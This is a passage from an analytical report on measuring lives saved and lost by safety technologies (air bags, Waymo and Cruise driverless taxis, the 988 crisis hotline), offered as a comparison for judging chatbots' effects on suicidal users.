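The increase at ages 6 to 10 was not statistically significant, but the other three changes were. In all, 348 children died in frontal crashes in seats with original bags, about 110 more than the driver comparison would predict without the bags. Investigators confirmed that such bags killed 146 children over much the same period. The gap between 146 and 110 may mean that the bags also saved a few dozen children, most likely older ones, but the data do not establish this because the excess could be anywhere from about 50 to 160.

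Air bags caused about 4% of frontal-crash deaths among the most vulnerable short drivers, who were unbelted women aged 70 or over and no taller than 5 feet 3 inches, compared with 42% among child passengers. Air bags reduced drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 19%, so these women probably still benefited on average, if the bags protected them in severe crashes as well as they protected other drivers.

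### Deaths counted, lives saved estimated

NHTSA's investigators confirmed each death individually by looking for evidence in the medical records and the vehicle's interior that the air bag had caused the fatal injury. They counted only crashes in which the vehicle's speed changed by less than 25 mph, which the person should otherwise have survived. Few people die in a crash like Sanders's, so it is reasonable to conclude that Alison would have lived without the air bag. In chatbot cases, it is rarely this clear what would have happened without the chatbot.

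The count of deaths is probably too low. NHTSA reviewed every child passenger's death in its national database of fatal crashes for possible air bag cases, but did not do the same for adults. The count also excludes anyone an air bag killed in a survivable crash above NHTSA's speed cutoff.

Investigators could not count the people saved in the same way, because a survivor of a severe crash might have lived without the bag. Glassbrenner and Starnes (2009), in *Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags*, call such case-by-case judgments "exceedingly difficult and highly subjective". NHTSA instead estimates the number saved from the number of deaths. If *N* people with air bags are in crashes that would have killed them without the bags, and the bags save a share *E* of them, then *F* = (1 − *E*)*N* people die and *EN* = *EF*/(1 − *E*) are saved.

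In an example from NHTSA's *Lives Saved FAQs* (2009), 4,305 unbelted drivers died in 2007 in passenger cars with frontal air bags. NHTSA puts the air bags' effectiveness for unbelted people at 14%, so it estimates that they saved 0.14 × 4,305 / 0.86, or 701 lives. If the true effectiveness were 7%, the same number of deaths would imply 324 lives saved.

Effectiveness is hard to measure because the database contains only crashes in which someone died. If an air bag saves the only person in danger, the crash is not recorded. The economists Levitt and Porter dealt with this by using only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died. They found that air bags were less effective than most researchers had thought and cost $1.6 million per life saved, compared with about $30,000 for seat belts.

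NHTSA's totals of lives saved also leave out children under 13 because, as Glassbrenner (2003) explains, the data did not support a reliable effectiveness rating for them. The totals would therefore be the same if air bags had killed twice as many children. The adult rating already accounts for adults killed by air bags, so calculating the overall balance requires subtracting only the children's deaths from the published total.

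### Warnings, the back seat and switches

NHTSA warned parents in 1991 not to put rear-facing infant seats in front of an air bag. On 27 October 1995, twelve days after Alison Sanders died, the agency began a campaign to get older children into the back seat as well. The next year it argued with bereaved parents over the wording of a new warning label. According to the National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026), officials wanted to mention only unbelted children and infants in rear-facing seats, because they feared that a broader warning would turn people against air bags. The parents wanted it to cover all children. The agency conceded, and from early 1997 new cars carried the message "Children can be killed or seriously injured by the airbag."

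NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* cites surveys in which the share of parents who thought children of eight or under could safely ride in front of an air bag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002. In crash data from three states, the share of children under four riding in front fell from 26% to 8% between 1995 and 2001, but among those aged 8 to 12 it fell only from 39% to 35%. In vehicles that still had the original bags, the rate of confirmed child deaths was 60% lower in 1998–2003 than in 1990–1997. Since these bags had not changed, most of the improvement probably came from changes in families' behaviour.

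The air bag warning was safer to follow than the one on antidepressants. A family could move the child to the back seat, and adults in front kept their air bags. A depressed teenager whose doctor stopped prescribing antidepressants might get no treatment.

Some children had to ride in front, however, and some drivers could not sit farther back. In January 1997 NHTSA proposed letting any owner have an air bag disconnected after reading a brochure. By November the bags had saved about 2,620 people and killed 87, and the final rule, NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), was much narrower. It allowed dealers to fit a switch only with NHTSA's approval, and only for an owner who certified that someone using the vehicle belonged to a risk group:

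- infants who had to ride in front in a rear-facing seat
- children aged 1 to 12 who had to ride in front
- drivers who could not keep 10 inches between breastbone and steering wheel
- people whose doctors said that a medical condition made the bag more dangerous than hitting the car's interior

Few owners used the exemption. By August 2002 only 12,513 vehicles were known to have one of these switches. Many pickup trucks came with a switch from the factory, and a survey in 2000 found that their drivers had turned the bag off for 74% of passengers aged 1 to 6 but only 30% of those aged 11 and 12. They had also turned it off for 56% of passengers aged 70 or over, most of whom would have been safer with it on. A chatbot company that restricts a feature for at-risk users can likewise miss some of them and restrict people who would have been better off with the feature, and it usually has to guess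 who is at risk.

### Less forceful and advanced air bags

In March 1997 NHTSA gave manufacturers a gentler alternative to the 30 mph barrier test so they could install less forceful air bags. It expected these to prevent about 44% of the deaths that bags caused among children aged 1 to 12, but to increase deaths among correctly seated adults by between 0.3% and 2.8%. It estimated that an increase near the bottom of that range would mean fewer extra adult deaths than children's lives saved. NHTSA went ahead without knowing where in the range the increase would fall, and so accepted some risk that total deaths would rise.

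By the 1999 model year, almost every new vehicle met the standard through the gentler test, and most had less forceful or otherwise redesigned bags. Kahane compared these vehicles with older ones over the same years, 1998 to 2003. Air bags caused 62 confirmed child deaths per billion vehicle-years in the newer vehicles and 353 in the older ones, a difference of 83%. Children's overall risk of death in frontal crashes was 45% lower than with the original bags. For children aged 1 to 10, the risk was about the same as with no passenger bag, while 11- and 12-year-olds still benefited from having one.

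Kahane found no significant change in adults' risk and concluded that the new bags had preserved the benefits of the old ones. For drivers, the best estimate was no change, with a confidence interval from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. But so many more adults than children die in frontal crashes that even a small increase would matter. Between 1990 and 2003, 29,361 drivers died in frontal crashes in vehicles with original bags. A 1% increase would have meant about 294 more deaths, twice the number of children those bags are confirmed to have killed. The study therefore does not rule out that the redesign caused more deaths than it prevented, although there is no evidence in the data that it did.

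A rule issued in May 2000 went further and required "advanced" air bags, which manufacturers began phasing in from September 2003. These bags either stay off when a child is in the seat or open gently enough not to cause serious injury. The rule added tests with dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman, so that manufacturers could no longer comply by protecting only an average-sized man.

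By June 2012 NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths and only two adult deaths from air bags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule*. The rule of 2000 was only part of the reason, because less forceful bags and changes in families' behaviour had already cut the rate at which air bags killed children by 93%. From 1990 to 2008 air bags killed more than 290 people in minor and moderate crashes, nearly 90% of them in vehicles made before 1998. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags saved 50,457 lives through 2017.

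### Repeal, free choice and Robert Sanders

Some critics wanted the government to stop requiring air bags. Sam Kazman, general counsel of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that buyers should choose. His *Every Air Bag A Wanted Air Bag* puts the reduction in the risk of death at 10% to 15% and says that a car's size and the roads it travels on matter far more. He objected that an air bag with a switch was still compulsory. The Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags* (1998) similarly objected to the proposed tests for advanced bags, saying that no single set of requirements could protect every occupant or suit every buyer's preferences.

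Kazman had a point about families who already owned one of these cars. Until January 1998, a dealer could not legally disable an air bag unless NHTSA made an exception, even if a child had to ride in front. But free choice works better for drivers deciding about their own air bags than for child passengers, who choose neither the car nor the seat. Most parents in 1996 also wrongly believed that the front seat was safe, so many would have chosen badly.

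The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *New Smart Air Bag Rule as Bad as the Original Mandate* (2000) warned that advanced bags could repeat the disaster because NHTSA was again relying on engineering simulations instead of experience on the road. The worry was reasonable after the failed prediction of 1980, but the record of the newer vehicles has not confirmed it.

Sanders blamed the design of the bags and founded Parents for Safer Air Bags. According to Public Citizen's *Safety Advocates Call for Recall of Chrysler Minivan Passenger Air Bags*, he said Chrysler, which made the van in which Alison died, had designed its minivan air bags without any crash tests using a child dummy. In Public Citizen's *Safety Advocates Urge Upgrade of Air Bag Test* (1998), he accused some manufacturers of exploiting a minimum standard "with lethal consequences". His group and three consumer organisations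 petitioned NHTSA to test for people of other sizes and in other positions, much as the 2000 rule later required.

Sanders compared the air bag that killed his daughter with a safer air bag, a comparison that also matters in product liability lawsuits, while supporters of repeal compared it with no air bag. He also did not want to weaken protection for adults. In October 1997 he opposed a Senate proposal to drop unbelted dummies from federal tests, according to The Auto Channel's *Parents' Group Blasts Auto Industry Over Air Bag Design* (1997). Some other bereaved parents wanted the government to rescind the air bag requirement, but Sanders told NBC News that he would never ride in a vehicle without an air bag (*Around 15,000 saved by air bags in last 20 years*).

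## Driverless cars measured against human drivers

NHTSA could only estimate how many people air bags had saved. Researchers can compare driverless taxis with human drivers more directly, because they know how far the taxis have driven and how often people crash per mile in the same cities. Nobody has an equivalent measure of exposure for chatbots. Most of the evidence on driverless taxis concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and carries passengers in several American cities.

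### Making the comparison fair

The basic measure is crashes per million miles. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police records and state mileage data for the places where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles.

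The choice of unit can also distort the result. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles, and Waymo's rate is based on crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

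Human crash rates also vary by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

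NHTSA estimates that human drivers also fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars compared with human drivers through June 2026 would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or air bag deployments.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes in which a driverless car brakes so abruptly that other drivers run into it. The count leaves out crashes that a Waymo provokes without making contact. Police data also omit vehicles that provoke a crash this way, so the comparison is consistent, but it could miss a kind of harm that is more common with driverless cars.

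### Waymo's results

Waymo (2026) announced in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles through March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June.

| Type of crash | Period | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | To March 2026 | 50 | 3 | 94% (83–99%) |
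| Serious or fatal injury | To June 2026 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | To March 2026 | 81 | 6 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | To June 2026 | 93 | 7 | 93% (85–97%) |

Waymo's published rates imply the counts of three serious crashes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, the usual method for rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. Waymo allows for uncertainty in the human rate, so its own intervals may be slightly wider. Even at the least favorable end of the range, its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

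The reduction varies by type of crash. Through June, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169, a 48% reduction. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

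### Outside checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has checked Waymo's record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of their crashes and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers.

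IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. The overall reduction is smaller than Waymo's 94% mainly because it includes minor crashes. For injury crashes, the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The institute also compared all of Waymo's reportable crashes with only those that human drivers had reported, which probably understates Waymo's advantage.

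Insurance claims partly reflect who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims against Waymo over 25 million miles than against human drivers. Waymo's newer cars could explain part of that difference, but the reduction was still 90% when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models.

The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel came off, slightly injuring the passenger. A comparison limited to driving software errors would have missed it.

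### Empty cars and other objections

A driverless car often travels with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 of the 64 crashes in the insurers' study involved an empty Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect using crashes from several companies that involved a significant injury, a tow or an air bag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. The share was 44% among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between human and driverless crashes.

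If Waymo's injury crashes followed the same pattern, a fleet that always carried passengers would have about 1.6 times as many, and Waymo's 82% advantage would fall to roughly 72%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed. Waymo answers that air bags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which one opened were also 82% less common. Empty cars therefore probably explain some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it.

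Both comparisons apply only to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the insurers' study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. None of the cities gets much snow. The results also cannot be extended to other companies, which had not supplied the driverless mileage that the insurers' institute needed to calculate their crash rates.

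Waymo combines the records of all its software versions, since splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. A dangerous update could therefore be hard to detect. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between the March and June analyses, in which they would have had about 0.6 serious-injury crashes at their average rate. Even if an update had tripled the risk, they would have had only about two. The insurers' institute warns that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion, and that reading each crash description by hand will soon be impractical.

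### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. NHTSA estimated a rate of about 1.2 for 2024, and its early figures for 2025 were lower. At a rate of 1.2, about 2.6 people would die over 220.6 million miles and 3.3 over 271.3 million. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads.

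With so few expected deaths, chance has a large effect. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 7% chance of completing 220.6 million miles without a death. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which ranges from far safer than human drivers to more than twice as dangerous.

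Counting deaths regardless of fault also makes it harder to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider. Neither death is evidence that Waymo's software drives badly, but both count as deaths in crashes involving its cars.

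If driverless cars had half the human death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 1.7 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at the 5% significance level. Until then, researchers must rely on serious injuries instead of deaths, much as the FDA relied on suicidality in antidepressant trials. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulations of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

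### How safe is safe enough?

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes the case for releasing driverless cars early. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because the cars began saving lives sooner and kept improving after release. Waymo cites this research to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

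The lower threshold would still allow many deaths. Suppose driverless cars replaced a tenth of American driving, and this driving would otherwise have caused 4,000 deaths a year. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 people a year, but 3,600 would still die, and the public could attribute many of those deaths to a handful of companies. If the public demanded a ban, the early release might save fewer lives than waiting. The RAND argument for early release is strongest where a regulator can keep the cars on the road while their makers fix them.

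A German government ethics commission reached a similar position in the same year. It said officials should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". The commission accepted that some accidents were unavoidable and did not specify how much safer the cars had to be. But it prohibited software from choosing between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. Its standard combines a net-benefit test for the technology with an absolute rule about its design.

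Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more demanding than the RAND threshold. It requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at improving road safety overall. The average driver is a lower standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as the average driver, a car that was only 10% safer than average would meet the RAND threshold but fail the British one.

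Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo says the same about sober drivers. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still meet the British standard on the roads it has studied, unless careful drivers' injury-crash rate is less than about a fifth of the average. The British wording also has the practical advantage that investigators can apply it to a single crash, because courts already judge motorists by what a competent and careful driver would have done. A balance of risks requires data from millions of miles.

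### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident, Smart Cities Dive reports. That is good advice for estimating an average crash rate, but a single event can reveal a defect that the average hides, or show that a company's reports are unreliable.

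On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

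The crash was weak evidence about Cruise's average safety. Cruise said its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, mostly in San Francisco. Waymo now uses a human rate for that city of 0.39 crashes causing serious or fatal injury per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance. IIHS attributes 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise between 2021 and 2024, including some with a human supervisor, but could not calculate a rate because it lacked suitable mileage data.

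The collision was much stronger evidence of a defect, because the car's records showed what the software had done and the rest of the fleet could make the same mistake. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in San Francisco have a serious crash about every 2.6 million miles, so the defect alone did not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Britain's ALARP test would still have required Cruise to fix it, because a software change cost little compared with the harm it could prevent.

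The department also accused Cruise of failing to show officials the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. Cruise at first disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

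Concealment matters beyond one crash because the safety statistics depend on companies' own reports. If a regulator cannot trust a company's reports, it cannot tell whether the company's cars prevent more harm than they cause, and that was a better reason to suspend Cruise than the injury itself. Jang examined 112 crashes in which federal data recorded that an air bag had opened, and in at least 20 of them the company's written description did not mention it. These omissions may be innocent, since companies record air bags separately on the same form.

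### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that the company contacted NHTSA the same day. Federal investigators opened inquiries, but Waymo continued to operate.

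One crash of this kind has little effect on the average. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes in their first 271.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. An eighth crash would change Waymo's reduction from 93% to about 91%. However, none of Waymo's published crash categories separates children from adults, so these figures cannot rule out a danger specific to children, like the one early air bags posed.

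According to Waymo's computer model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the software reacted better than a person would have once the child appeared. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough before then, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around. A careful driver might already have slowed down. If the records showed that Waymo's cars routinely passed schools too fast, the crash would be evidence of a fixable defect, even though the child was not badly hurt.

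A defect can also be discovered before it injures anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped for children, which is illegal throughout the United States. No one had been hurt, so the problem did not appear in the injury statistics.

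## Crisis hotlines

Crisis hotlines have talked to suicidal people for more than 60 years without a record comparable to Waymo's counts of miles and crashes, because a hotline rarely learns what happens to a caller after the call ends. Some callers die by suicide, and no trial has shown that hotlines reduce deaths, yet governments fund them and the public accepts them. The largest American service, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, received 6.5 million contacts by phone, text and online message in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that demand in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier.

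### Acceptance before evidence

*The Journey Toward 988* (Draper and McKeon, 2024) traces American hotlines to the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, which opened a 24-hour line in 1962 and soon staffed it with volunteers. At the time, communities mostly left suicidal crises to the police and psychiatric hospitals. A hotline was free, anonymous and open all night. More than 200 crisis centres were operating by 1971, but even in the 1990s there was no clear evidence that they reduced callers' distress or suicidal feelings, let alone deaths.

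Hotlines probably gained acceptance easily because the alternatives were poor. A conversation with a volunteer cost little and looked better than a visit from the police or no help at all. Callers were also in danger before they called, so the hotline did not seem to have caused a later death. People expected hotlines to treat callers well but not to keep every caller alive, and Freedenthal expects something similar of chatbots.

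Congress funded a national hotline network in 2001. It opened in January 2005 as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline and switched to the number 988 in July 2022. The federal grant required centres to take part in research by independent evaluators, and 68 centres contributed to 15 published studies over 20 years. Draper and McKeon's history of the network includes the unflattering results, although Draper used to direct the Lifeline and McKeon works for the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the agency that funds it.

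### Listening in on calls

*Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues, 2007) reported the least favourable results. The researchers listened silently to 2,611 calls at 14 centres and rated what the helpers did. Quality varied greatly between centres, and helpers did not systematically assess the risk of suicide.

*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) gives figures for 1,431 of the calls. Helpers never asked 723 of these callers, just over half, whether they were suicidal. Helpers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had chosen a method, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was under way. These assessments fell short of national accreditation guidelines and of the procedures set by the centres' own directors.

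On 33 of the monitored calls, the caller was in the middle of a suicide attempt. Helpers are known to have sent emergency services to six of these callers, and eight others changed their minds during the call. The researchers heard nothing that reduced the danger to the other 19, and nobody knows how many of them died.

The same study found that by the end of the call, 49% of callers were less helpless and 40% were more hopeful. Mishara's group concluded that the centres may have saved some lives.

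The network would have failed a zero-tolerance standard because of how it handled those 19 calls. SAMHSA kept funding it, and the Lifeline wrote minimum standards for assessing risk, which every centre had to adopt during 2007. The Lifeline later added a policy on callers in immediate danger. Joiner and colleagues point out that mental health professionals and family doctors also often fail to ask about suicide, so closing the hotlines would not have sent callers to people who reliably did better. Keeping the network open and setting standards was a sensible response to failures that training could fix, but it was slow. The Lifeline did not introduce uniform training for all its counsellors until 2022.

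Two companion studies measured how callers felt. One of them, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight centres during their calls and reached 380 of them again about three weeks later. Suicidal feelings fell significantly during the calls. Hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling afterwards, but intent to die did not, and 43% of those reached had felt suicidal again since the call. The study had no comparison group, and because people tend to call when they feel worst, many would have felt somewhat better later without the call. The 65% who were not followed up may also have done worse than those who were.

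Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, studied 1,617 callers whom the centres had classed as in crisis but not suicidal, and followed up 801. Of these, 52 said they had been thinking about suicide when they called, and 27 said they had told the person who answered.

Gould's group later monitored 1,507 calls from suicidal people to 17 centres to study a training course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors felt less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end, according to Draper and McKeon. Studies like this compare two versions of a service, so researchers do not have to turn anyone away, which is the main ethical objection to comparing a hotline with no hotline. A chatbot company could compare two versions of its model in the same way. But a caller who feels better at the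 end of a call may still die weeks later, and none of these studies was designed to measure deaths.

### Callers who say the hotline saved them

The most direct claim that hotlines save lives comes from callers. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025), counsellors at 12 centres asked 1,169 suicidal adults if they could be contacted later, and 900 agreed. The researchers interviewed 437 of them, on average 13 days after the call. Asked to what extent the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 69.6% answered "a lot" and 18.5% "a little". Seven people answered "not at all", and nobody said the call had made things worse. Another 10% said the question did not apply because they had not been at risk of acting.

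These answers cannot be a literal count of lives saved. About a quarter of Lifeline callers are suicidal, according to an earlier study by Gould's group. If a quarter of the 6.5 million contacts in 2024 came from suicidal people, and the hotline had saved 88% of them, it would have prevented about 1.4 million deaths that year. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and the suicide rate was lower in 2002, before the Lifeline opened, than in 2022. Even if every suicidal caller got in touch ten times a year, the total would be about 143,000, which is still implausible.

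Most suicidal people survive with or without a call. Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 14.3 million Americans seriously considered suicide in 2024, about 290 for every death. In the terms used earlier, most callers who credit the hotline are probably immune rather than saved. The call may still have stopped them from attempting suicide that night. But preventing an attempt does not necessarily prevent a death, since most people survive an attempt, and 41% of those interviewed had already had suicidal thoughts again.

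The callers' other answers also suggest that many did not mean the statement literally. When asked how likely they had been to act on their thoughts, 111 people said "not at all likely". In the whole sample, only 44 people said the question about being stopped did not apply, and seven said the call had not stopped them. So at least 57 people credited the call with stopping them from acting on their thoughts, but also said they had not been at all likely to do so. Even callers at higher risk were no more likely than others to answer "a lot" instead of "a little".

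The wording of the question also affects the results. In the 2007 follow-up, interviewers asked suicidal callers an open question about what had helped. Only 44 callers (11.6%) volunteered that the call had prevented them from killing or harming themselves.

Callers know some things researchers cannot observe, such as how strong the urge was and what weakened it. Their accounts are most convincing when they had already begun an attempt and can say what made them stop, but only two interviewees had an attempt in progress when they called. Someone who had felt suicidal for months without acting has much less reason to be sure what kept them from acting. The same test applies to chatbot users such as Stephen.

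Interviews are even worse at detecting harm, because they exclude anyone who died. Gould and colleagues also left out callers who needed emergency services, and counsellors asked people to take part only at the end of a call, so they were unlikely to ask anyone who hung up in anger. Stephen, whose hotline call left her feeling more alone, might never have entered such a study. No caller interviewed said the hotline had made them more likely to kill themselves, but this is therefore weak evidence that it had that effect on no one.

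### 988 and the suicide rate

RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* noted that no study had shown that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate. The change to 988 gave researchers a new chance to look for such an effect, because the short number and extra money greatly increased calls. In an April 2026 research letter in *JAMA*, Vishal Patel and colleagues at Harvard Medical School modelled suicides among people aged 15 to 34 from 1999 to June 2022 and projected the trend to December 2024. The model predicted 39,901 deaths, but there were 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*.

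Suicide in the United States had been rising for most of two decades. If the rise was about to level off anyway, the model would count that as lives saved. Patel's group therefore made several comparisons, which the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* describes.

| Group | Suicides compared with projection |
|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, whole United States | 11.0% lower |
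| Ages 15–34, 10 states where 988 calls grew most | 18.2% lower |
| Ages 15–34, 10 states where 988 calls grew least | 10.6% lower |
| Americans over 65, who use the hotline less | 4.5% lower |
| Young people in England, where the crisis line did not change | No reduction |

The comparisons with older Americans and with England make it less likely that the whole difference is an error in the model. Deaths from cancer among young adults did not fall either, so young people were not simply becoming healthier. But none of these comparisons rules out the effects of other changes in young Americans' lives. The pandemic was ending, and schools were introducing suicide prevention programmes. Leaving the pandemic years out of the model did not remove the difference, but that does not show how young people would have fared after the pandemic without 988.

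The comparison between states is the most relevant evidence, but also the least convincing. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher, told Scientific American that states with more 988 calls may also have invested more in other kinds of suicide prevention (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*). The states where calls grew least still had a 10.6% reduction, which suggests that much of the national decline had other causes.

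If the state projections add up to the national one, suicides also did not fall steadily as calls rose. The 30 states in the middle must have had a smaller average reduction than the 10 where calls grew least, because otherwise the 18.2% fall in the top group would have pulled the national figure well above 11%. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) nevertheless calls the difference between states a "dose-response pattern" and adds, "The question now is not whether 988 works". The evidence does not justify that statement, or the description of the 4,372 deaths as "lives saved" in Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

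Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, found the opposite. Before 988, centres in some states failed to answer many of the calls routed to them, so these states had the most to gain from the new funding. The economists used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in these states with changes in states where centres had missed a smaller share of calls. The centres that had missed the most calls began answering more of them, but suicide deaths did not detectably fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

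This is a better comparison than Patel's because the gaps existed before 988, so they do not depend on how enthusiastically each state promoted the number. But the design cannot detect a benefit that reached every state equally, such as having a memorable number. Calls that a local centre misses go to a backup centre elsewhere, so the study partly compares local counsellors with more distant ones. It gives good reason to doubt that expanding local centres quickly reduces deaths, but it does not show what would happen if nobody answered.

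*Lives on the Line*, an undergraduate thesis (Zhu, 2025), found that state laws funding the 988 hotline increased calls by 4.3% but had no significant effect on suicides. An extra dollar of funding per resident was associated with a 0.5% fall in suicides. That estimate is fragile, partly because official data leave out counts between one and nine, and Zhu replaced missing values with zeros.

Suicide deaths in the United States rose by nearly 250 in 2025 even though contacts to the 988 hotline kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). Neither this one-year rise nor the earlier fall is strong evidence of whether the hotline works.

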